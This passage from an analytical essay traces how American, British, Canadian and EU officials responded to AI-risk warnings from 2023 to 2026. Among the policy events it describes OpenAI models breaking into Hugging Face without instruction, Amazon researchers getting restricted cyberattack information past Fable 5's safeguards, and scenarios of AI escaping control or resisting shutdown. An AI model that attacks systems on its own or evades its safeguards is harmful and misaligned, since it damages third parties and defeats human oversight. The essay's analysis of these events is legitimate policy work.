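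No important decision in the following weeks clearly came from the briefing. On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But Sanders had announced the ban before Hinton spoke. Six days after the bill was presented, Johnson joined Trump and the heads of several technology companies at the White House. Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports.

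*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by 9 October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". It adds that a possible Senate bill from the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar still seemed a long way from a deal.

Congress was already acting on AI before Hinton arrived, so he deserves little of the credit for this. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill within a week, and that Ted Cruz was working on it with Thune and Klobuchar. Senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).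 The day before the briefing, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

Public opinion is another rival explanation. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% of Americans wanted to slow AI development for safety even if China got ahead. It also describes Republicans in close races departing from Trump's position. Senator Susan Collins wanted to balance AI's promise with its risks, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI". Candidates in close races have reason to take these positions whether or not a Nobel laureate has persuaded them.

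### Bengio and the Senate

Bengio testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. He asked for national and international regulation, much more safety research, and work on defences against AI systems that nobody controls. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework proposing licences for the most advanced models and an independent body to issue them.

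Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, which never became law, was probably the closest either scientist came to getting an American licensing law. But Sam Altman had recommended licensing to the same subcommittee in May, before Bengio appeared. The two senators later proposed a narrower bill on government testing. Both seem to have taken the danger seriously for years, and Bengio may have helped, but they heard similar warnings from many people.

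Senators heard from both Bengio and people in EA-linked groups. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer and three other senators held a forum on AI risks, including doomsday scenarios. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office, lists Bengio next to Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group that Holden Karnofsky had once declined to support. Bengio therefore had no more access than Bourgon that day. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has opposed strict AI rules, also attended. Max Tegmark had complained at an earlier forum in the series that Congress was moving too slowly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

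The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, also held three briefings in the summer of 2023, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. Their roadmap, published in May 2024, recommended large increases in research spending and left most regulation to the committees. Fox News notes that by September 2026 Congress had still not passed any guardrails on AI development.

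Sanders claimed at an event in April 2026 that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. That isn't quite fair, because senators did discuss it at the forums, where they listened to Bengio and several others who expected catastrophe, though they didn't legislate afterward.

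### Governments and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio has had more formal recognition outside the United States. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government chose him to chair what became the *International AI Safety Report*. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

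The report summarises evidence and, by design, recommends no policies. This makes it unusually useful for this question, because a government could support it without accepting licensing, a slowdown or any other remedy. Its claims are also more cautious than its chairman's, and many sceptics could accept its 2026 conclusions about loss of control.

The United States nevertheless declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it appeared in February, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Britain, China and the European Union backed it. Signing didn't require anyone to adopt a regulation, so a dislike of regulation doesn't explain the refusal very directly. The administration may have expected an endorsement to strengthen later calls for rules, or it may have disliked the subject.

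The refusal doesn't look like a judgement on Bengio either. In January 2026 Trump had ordered the United States to leave dozens of international organisations, so his officials were turning down much less controversial projects than the one Bengio chaired. They would probably have given the same answer if the chairman had been an American with a Nobel Prize.

The governments that kept supporting the report did not necessarily act on it. Britain funded the report and housed the team that produced it, but by early 2026 it still hadn't delivered the binding regulation it had promised. British officials may have thought the report was excellent and still postponed the bill.

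Bengio's clearest effect on rules was in Europe, where he helped shape the details of a policy that legislators had already adopted. After passing its AI Act, the European Union appointed him as one of several experts to chair the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, which companies can choose whether to sign, was finished in July 2025. It explains how to meet the Act's requirements for the most powerful models and lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess.

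### Bengio in Canada

Canadian officials should have been receptive to Bengio. He founded Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and had advised the federal government on AI since 2019. Few politicians there could call him an outsider, and none had much reason to think he was acting for Californian philanthropists.

In 2022 Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. Bengio told a parliamentary committee in early 2024 that the country needed a law quickly. The bill died in January 2025 when Justin Trudeau, who was about to resign as prime minister, suspended Parliament. Every other unfinished government bill died too, and this one dealt more with discrimination and ordinary harm than with catastrophe, so its death wasn't a rejection of Bengio's warnings.

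The next government did not revive it. Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, said in June 2025 that Canada, Bengio's own country, would put less weight on warnings and regulation and would make sure the economy benefited. His position was close to the one Vance had taken in Paris.

Bengio had urged the Canadian government to build a public supercomputer at a cost of about C$1 billion. Its 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million for a new AI safety institute. In March 2025, the government chose Bengio to chair an advisory group on safe and secure AI.

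The Canadian government seems to have objected to Bengio's remedy more than it distrusted him or disbelieved his warning. It gave him posts and a safety institute, so it presumably respected him and thought the risk at least worth studying. The advice it followed involved spending in Canada, which Canadian companies and universities wanted anyway. It did not follow the advice that would have restricted them.

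### Yann LeCun and other doubters

Officials who wanted reassurance from an eminent scientist could turn to Yann LeCun. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, according to Futurism's *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. In 2023 he called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous", and that September he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, argued against the doomsday scenarios at the forum where Bengio spoke.

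The disagreement makes it harder to fault officials for doing nothing. The official in the earlier example starts at 10% and would act at 40%. If all three Turing winners are as reliable as the trusted source in that example and reached their views independently, the warnings from Hinton and Bengio raise the official's estimate to 64%. LeCun's reassurance cancels one of those warnings and lowers the estimate to 31%, which is too low for the official to act. An official who listened only to LeCun would end up at about 3%.

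Three famous men are a poor sample of a field, and the 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites is better evidence that Hinton and Bengio are not eccentric. LeCun also worked for a company that would have had to obey any new rules. But Hinton's admirers can't consistently tell an official to defer to great scientists while leaving out the one who disagrees. The pioneers who were worried didn't agree with one another about the dangers or the remedies either, as Fortune (2023) noted within days of Hinton's resignation.

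American critics seem to have made oddly little use of LeCun in September 2026. Trump, Johnson and Cruz could have replied to the panic by saying that one of the three "godfathers" of AI thought it was nonsense. In their reported remarks, they talked about elections, China and the companies' motives. If they had weighed the scientists' arguments and found them weak, I would expect at least some of them to mention a scientist who had reached the same conclusion. But politicians don't usually cite sources when they insult people, so I would not read too much into the omission.

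That last inference is weakened because some people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe still support action. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told lawmakers that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, according to Rep. Min's office. He then asked the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research". An official who heard him could vote for the research money without believing in catastrophe.

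### Compared with EA-linked groups

| | Hinton | Bengio | EA-linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White House, Downing Street, senators | Senate testimony; official posts in Britain, Canada and the EU | Senate forums; Horizon fellows in congressional offices |
| Public respect | High among Democrats; Trump's officials mostly ignored him | High abroad; Trump's officials mostly ignored him | Criticism from 2023; attacks by name from 2025 |
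| Agreement with the claim | Sanders and Kennedy voiced similar fears; Trump denied them | Many governments backed his report; the United States declined in 2026 | Christiano's appointment suggests some under Biden |
| Policy result | None that is clearly his | A European code; research money in Canada; no binding Canadian law | Some appointments and research grants; no licensing law |

Hinton and Bengio's biggest advantage was public respect. None of the American officials who attacked effective altruism in 2025 and 2026 seems to have attacked either scientist as forcefully. Hegseth and the author of the White House memo joked about shrimp and sanctimony, but those jokes don't work on Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, so it was easier to leave him out.

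Officials' respect for Hinton and Bengio made little difference to policy in Washington. Neither the scientists nor the EA-linked groups obtained a federal licensing law, and both did better at getting money for research. In California, both men supported SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. If officials had rejected the warnings mainly because of effective altruism, Hinton and Bengio should have had noticeably more success with Trump's administration than they did.

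### Whether the two men count as different messengers

The comparison works only if officials saw Hinton and Bengio as separate from effective altruism, and for Bengio that is debatable. Open Philanthropy gave Mila $2.4 million in 2017 for research on AI safety. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with about $30 million from donors who included Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn both appear on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the money behind AI doom, so a critic could easily link Bengio to the movement.

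The grants don't explain Bengio's opinion well, because he had worked on neural networks for decades and was already famous when he received the first grant. He began to warn loudly about extinction only in 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT could do. But his nonprofit, LawZero, needs donors who worry about AI, and an official may fairly take that into account now.

Hinton seems to have no comparable funding. He also gave up a job at Google to speak out, which counts in his favour. He has signed some of the same statements as EA-linked groups, including the 2023 extinction statement and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Bengio signed both, as well as the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, which Hinton did not sign.

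Their arguments also overlap with the movement's. Hinton told a conference at MIT in 2023 that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us", which is close to what Nick Bostrom had argued nine years earlier. Hinton may have reached this conclusion on his own, but an official who has already heard it from an EA-linked group may not count him as an independent source.

Hinton's politics are a more serious problem for the comparison. He told the *Guardian* in 2023 that he was a socialist. *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025) reports that he appeared with Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025 to talk about unemployment and the lack of regulation. He has argued that the AI industry can't make a profit without replacing human workers, and Fortune (2026) covered part of one of his talks under the heading "That is the capitalist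 system". A Republican senator who had never heard of effective altruism would still have a partisan reason to discount him.

Sanders's events have probably made this worse. His April 2026 event included scientists from China, and its audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the foreign guests. The same complaint would apply to Hinton, who is British-Canadian, and Bengio, who is Canadian. Critics could also object to Bengio's work for the British government and the European Union. Cruz had already made that kind of complaint about the Centre for the Governance of AI.

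## How officials received warnings from national-security sources

Republicans could discount Hinton for his politics and Bengio for his work for other governments, reasons unrelated to effective altruism. A former Pentagon strategist or the National Security Agency (NSA) is much harder to dismiss in that way. American officials did act on security sources' warnings about hacking, and in June 2026 those warnings led them to take more drastic action than any effective altruist had persuaded them to take. Officials also listened to the few security figures who warned that people could lose control of AI, but did little in response.

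### Three proposals from 2024

In November 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on the technology, to study the risks of AI. TIME puts the contract at $250,000. Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon strategist, interviewed more than 200 people for the company and published their findings in March 2024. They warned that the most advanced AI could, at worst, threaten the human species with extinction (Egan, *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*). They feared that foreign powers might steal American AI and use it as a weapon, and that the laboratories developing it might lose control of it (Claims Journal, *Government Commissioned Report*, 2024).

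They asked Congress to limit the computing power developers may use to train a model, and to have a new agency set the limit. They also wanted the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), with jail as a possible penalty.

The Business Standard's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans* reports that the State Department confirmed it had commissioned the work. The department did not adopt the findings as its own, and Congress passed no such limit. Not all outside experts dismissed the report. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), data scientist David Bader said it contained "a lot of hype" but also many real threats. Distrust of the people who wrote the report doesn't easily explain the outcome, because the State Department had chosen and paid them. Still, a four-person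 contractor doesn't have the standing of an intelligence agency, and many officials would have balked at the remedies whoever proposed them.

The next proposal left out loss of control. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the Senate AI Working Group a framework for "extreme risks", meaning biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They wanted a federal body to oversee the hardware, development and release of only the largest future models, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Jack Reed). Romney spoke of risks to "our humanity at large", but he proposed to stop foreign adversaries and other bad actors.

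The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) praised the senators in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) and asked them to also cover AI systems that become hard to control even when well-meaning people use them. It wanted developers to test for this during training as well as before release.

In December the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office to review models for national-security risks and prohibited companies from releasing risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) added radiological weapons to the list of threats but still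 didn't mention loss of control. But an advocacy group that supported the bill wrote that it would guard against both "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). The sponsors and their allies seem to have presented the same bill differently to different audiences, and the sponsors evidently thought that emphasizing weapons would win more support in the Senate.

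The bill expired within weeks. Its sponsors had introduced it on 19 December, at the end of a Congress and of Romney's career, so its failure is weak evidence of what other senators thought of the danger.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was worried that China would be first to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it (MeriTalk). This concern is different from the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an official who accepted the commission's warning would have a reason to ignore anyone asking for a pause.

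Congress didn't set up the programme. But the commission's request suited the new administration, which wanted to outcompete China and regulate lightly, as Axios (2025) noted when it interviewed two of the commissioners. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in scientific research, and compared it to the Manhattan Project, though it was much more modest than a race to general intelligence.

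### Loss of control in the language of defence

The next two warnings included loss of control. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which applied the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI. Schmidt had run Google and chaired a national commission on AI and security, and Wang headed Scale AI, which sold to the Pentagon. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement and received money from Open Philanthropy. The group therefore had a link to EA through Hendrycks, though few people would have guessed it from Schmidt's and Wang's names.

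*Superintelligence Strategy* warned that a rival state could use AI to dominate the others, that terrorists could use it to make weapons, and that developers could lose control of it, especially if they let AI systems rapidly design their own successors. The paper predicted that states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to dominance. It also called for governments to track advanced chips and protect model weights from theft. It opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would detect the project and might attack it.

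Within four months, people with strong security credentials had recommended racing to build the most powerful AI and had warned that racing would provoke sabotage. Officials adopted neither plan. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for testing advanced models for national-security risks and exploring ways to locate exported chips. Both ideas had many other supporters by then, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deserve little of the credit.

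Mark Beall, who had helped to write the Gladstone report, spoke in June 2025 at a hearing on advanced AI held by the House select committee on competition with China. The committee had invited him along with Jack Clark of Anthropic and the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken. Beall told members that the United States should win the commercial race with China, but warned that the winner of a race to superintelligence might not be able to control what it had built. He asked for government testing, tighter protection of American technology, and talks with China about the danger.

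Members of both parties took this seriously. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of such a system. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who later became a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, asked about AI systems that do their own research. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said he was preparing legislation on the safety of general AI. No one laughed at Beall or asked who funded him. But Clark, who worked for an EA-linked company and sat at the same table, was treated much the same way, so Beall's years at the Pentagon probably don't explain the politeness.

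That December, Congress used the annual defence law to order the Pentagon to set up a committee on the most advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. Planning takes few resources, and nobody in the industry had to change anything, so an official could support the committee even if they thought the danger was very small.

### How Mythos changed minds in the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems. The announcement drew a response unlike any that a think tank or campaign had produced.

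The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was among the first to react. On 7 April he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about the model (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026)). Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* reports that he was already concerned about the systems that move money between banks. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), he then took his fears to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who was receptive although she didn't usually deal with AI. Bessent and Wiles met Dario Amodei on 17 April.

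Vice President Vance had mocked hand-wringing about AI safety in Paris, but he changed his tone fourteen months later, after a White House briefing. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes an April call on which he told the heads of the largest AI companies that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. "We all need to work together on this," he said.

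Officials believed the warning within days, even though it came from Anthropic, which the Pentagon was still fighting in court. If they had discounted whatever EA-linked people told them, they would likely have discounted this too, particularly since a company profits when customers believe its product is extraordinarily powerful.

Officials could test Anthropic's model themselves instead of relying on the company's word. By early May the NSA was using the model, Mythos, to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. Suppose a test finds serious flaws 90% of the time if a model is dangerous and 5% of the time if it isn't. An official who initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10% should raise that estimate to about 67% if the test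 finds such flaws, whoever suggested running it. The distrusted source in the earlier example could raise the same official's estimate only to 10.5%.

David Sacks was not convinced. He complained on his podcast that people were "treating this like some existential threat", and thought it wasn't one as long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their defences. Voters may also have influenced the shift. GZERO Media points out that only a minority viewed AI positively and that many were angry about data centres. But polls don't explain why Bessent called in the bankers, or why he did it that week.

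Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael also feared that AI would be misused, despite their contempt for effective altruism. A White House official told TechCentral.ie that both men thought people could abuse the technology and wanted to keep it out of China's hands.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

By May the administration was drafting an executive order that would let the government examine the most powerful models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief White House economic adviser, compared the expected process to the approval of new drugs. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand.

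Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had spoken with Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg between the previous night and that morning. Musk has denied killing the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. A source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

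All of this could have come from an official who distrusted the people behind the policy. But on 2 June Trump signed almost the same text. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes. The Commerce Department would have a say, and the government would get a model up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, instead of up to 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

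WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the White House that it couldn't put off an order forever because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump approved the 30-day version once he felt enough of the industry supported it. Sacks, who had opposed the first version, joined the deciding meeting by phone. He had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

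The claim about AI was the same on both dates, and people had already called the order a doomer project. The cost to companies had changed, and so had the number of people in the room whom Trump trusted. This is rather good evidence that Trump objected to the remedy, but it also fits the view that he was protecting an industry and stopped objecting when the industry did.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is almost entirely about hacking. Under it, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The order mentions neither loss of control nor biological weapons, though the 2024 senators had put biological weapons first on their list. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that resisted shutdown, would fall outside the order unless it also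 had advanced cyber capabilities.

Observers disagreed about who had won. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a commentator on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, called the order a fairly major win for the administration's safety contingent, and also a mistake. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, concluded that the supporters of rapid development were still in charge. Both had a point, because Sacks lost the argument over whether to have an order but won most of the arguments about its contents.

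### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing it and found a way to get restricted information about cyberattacks.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They told him to take it to Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about every company's most advanced models. At least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

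The NSA had already been pressing for emergency export controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had lost the trust of security officials by adding about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

On Trump's instructions, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the rule covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it had to shut off both models for everyone. When Amodei called Lutnick to tell him, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according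 to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Several cybersecurity experts thought officials had overreacted. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a network would ask. Others wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness. Officials acted on this danger without demanding overwhelming proof. They intervened at once against a product with a huge number of users, based on a disputed report, three months before Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

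Hostility to Anthropic is an obvious alternative explanation. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's administration on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the move was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks denied that the move was connected with the Pentagon dispute and said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic said it had received 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

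The quarrel probably made officials less patient with Anthropic. But Bessent, who received the warning from Jassy, had spent two months rebuilding relations with the company, so he is unlikely to have acted out of hostility. The government also soon restrained a competitor, though with a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic had received. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners on 26 June and had to wait until 8 July for clearance to launch more widely.

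Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA rejected its first fixes and asked for more. Both models returned on 1 July. It is not yet clear exactly who persuaded whom, because much of this account comes from unnamed people with an interest in how the story is told. According to S&P Global, the official in charge of export controls would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's reported role when asked about it in the House.

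### Licensing by another name

The June order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence. In August, Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because a company that has watched the government remove a competitor's product will treat the next "voluntary" request as an order. Conner works for a liberal think tank and plainly distrusts Trump, though he allowed that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate.

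The administration finished its framework for testing models in early August and kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could share their models with other governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described a wider shift, with decisions about access to AI moving out of open politics and into the national-security system.

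Gladstone, several senators and some company heads had asked for some form of licensing, but Congress did not enact it. The administration then built something similar in about three months. The change looks especially odd given Lutnick's record. In June 2025, when he removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI institute, he complained that people used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, but a year later he invoked national security himself.

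So these officials didn't object to government control of AI as such. They may have objected to control they couldn't exercise at their own discretion. A licensing law would have set standards in advance and given companies a right to challenge decisions, while an unpublished framework leaves the president free to be strict in June and relaxed in September. That September the administration chose a voluntary accord with the companies over any new law.

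Some legislators wanted the law as well. Roll Call reports that on 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring companies to give a new safety board access to their models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, but said he shared the concern about AI safety. The same day, Josh Hawley argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory testing on national-security grounds. His earlier bill with Richard Blumenthal listed loss of control among the dangers to test for, so he too may have thought security was the better argument to lead with.

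### When the messenger and the claim change together

The NSA and the Treasury talked about hackers, banks and China, while the groups that officials ridiculed were best known for warning that AI might escape human control. Officials could also test Mythos, a working model, but nobody had an equivalent demonstration of a machine takeover. Mythos is therefore weak evidence that officials listen to the NSA and the Treasury but not to effective altruists.

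| Warning | Did it include loss of control? | Remedy | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone report, 2024 | Yes | Limits on training; possible ban on publishing powerful models | Adopted none of the main limits |
| Four senators' framework, 2024 | No | Federal oversight of the largest models | Let the bill die |
| US-China commission, 2024 | No | A state programme to build general AI first | Did not create it |
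| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Yes, among other dangers | Deterrence; security for chips and weights | Took up some similar ideas on chips and testing |
| Beall's testimony, 2025 | Yes | Testing; talks with China | Asked sympathetic questions |
| Mythos, 2026 | No | Early access; withdrawal of two models | Did both |

The four senators' framework and the US-China commission's plan both failed, so neither security credentials nor leaving out loss of control was enough to succeed. The Mythos case, unlike either, included a demonstration. This suggests that the demonstration was the main reason it succeeded, but one success is weak evidence for a general rule, and an insider such as Bessent has advantages that no outside commission can match.

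In an ideal test, the same security official would warn the same audience about hacking and about loss of control, with equally good evidence for each. The closest case was unplanned and came in July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. This was a cyberattack and also a small failure of control, because no person had told the models to attack that company. Senators of both parties demanded answers. Trump, who had acted within a day on a flaw in Fable, called the wider alarm a hoax in September.

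The comparison is still imperfect. In June, officials could remove two models from one disliked company and be finished in three weeks. In September, people were asking them to slow a whole industry seven weeks before an election. Trump may have rejected the warning, the proposed slowdown, or both.

### Jason Matheny

Officials could accurately have described Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, as either an intelligence veteran or one of effective altruism's most successful members. He directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, sat on the national AI commission that Schmidt chaired, and held technology and security posts in Biden's White House. Earlier he had worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and the security centre he founded at Georgetown University started with a large grant from Open Philanthropy.

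Matheny's influence was greatest under Biden. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped to draft that year's executive order, including its requirement that developers report on their most powerful models. That was a bigger policy success than Hinton or Bengio had in Washington. About six weeks after Biden signed the order, the House Science Committee criticised the plan to give RAND a research grant. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but Matheny's role isn't needed to explain that, because Trump had made a general promise to undo Biden's AI policy.

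Matheny and RAND have addressed both forms of the claim. In a 2024 paper for the Hoover Institution, Matheny, Schmidt and two other security scholars listed threats for the government to assess, starting with those from "the worst people and governments". *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a *Science* article that RAND lists among its publications, warns of an irreversible loss of human control. Bengio and Hinton were its leading authors, so a reader who found it on RAND's website would have associated the warning with eminent scientists, a defence institution and a grantee of an EA-linked funder.

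## How officials received company heads, conservatives and religious leaders

Company heads, conservatives and religious leaders all warned about advanced AI in 2025 and 2026. A Republican administration had little reason to mistake Elon Musk, Steve Bannon or an evangelical pastor for an effective altruist, and many of the people giving these warnings could reach Trump more easily than an EA-linked think tank could. They obtained some voluntary promises from the industry but no slowdown and no binding federal law. Some of Trump's allies also began to call them a front for effective altruists.

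### The September call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Amodei thought AI was improving too fast for safety research to keep up, and wanted independent auditors and international rules, according to Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reports that Amodei also asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

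Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) adds that Amodei warned of swarms of AI agents that could take over the internet in as little as six months, which means as early as March 2027. Few warnings about loss of control include a date. But he said only that this could happen, so he wouldn't be proven wrong if it hadn't happened by then.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day. Musk's agreement is the most useful evidence of the three, because he had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, and the two had made up after a later quarrel. If Trump rejected the warnings because he distrusted effective altruists, Musk's support should have made some difference.

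It had no visible effect. Trump told reporters in Ireland the next day that "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He was more open to guardrails than to the warnings themselves, the reverse of Vance's position in Paris. On 14 September, alongside the posts about a hoax, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He attacked Amodei by name but seems not to have attacked Musk or Altman, who had said much the same thing. Trump's dislike of Amodei probably explains why he singled him out, but not why he rejected a view that Musk shared.

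### What the Accord conceded

Fifteen days after those posts, Amodei had lunch at the White House with Trump, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. That day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Under the one-page pact, each company should set up four layers of checks, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the pact "morally binding", meaning that it can't be enforced.

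The government had accepted the least demanding part of what Amodei wanted. Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and Altman had said OpenAI would match that. The Accord didn't slow anything down, and its reported terms don't include an antitrust waiver. Roll Call reports that the commitments could later become legally binding. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

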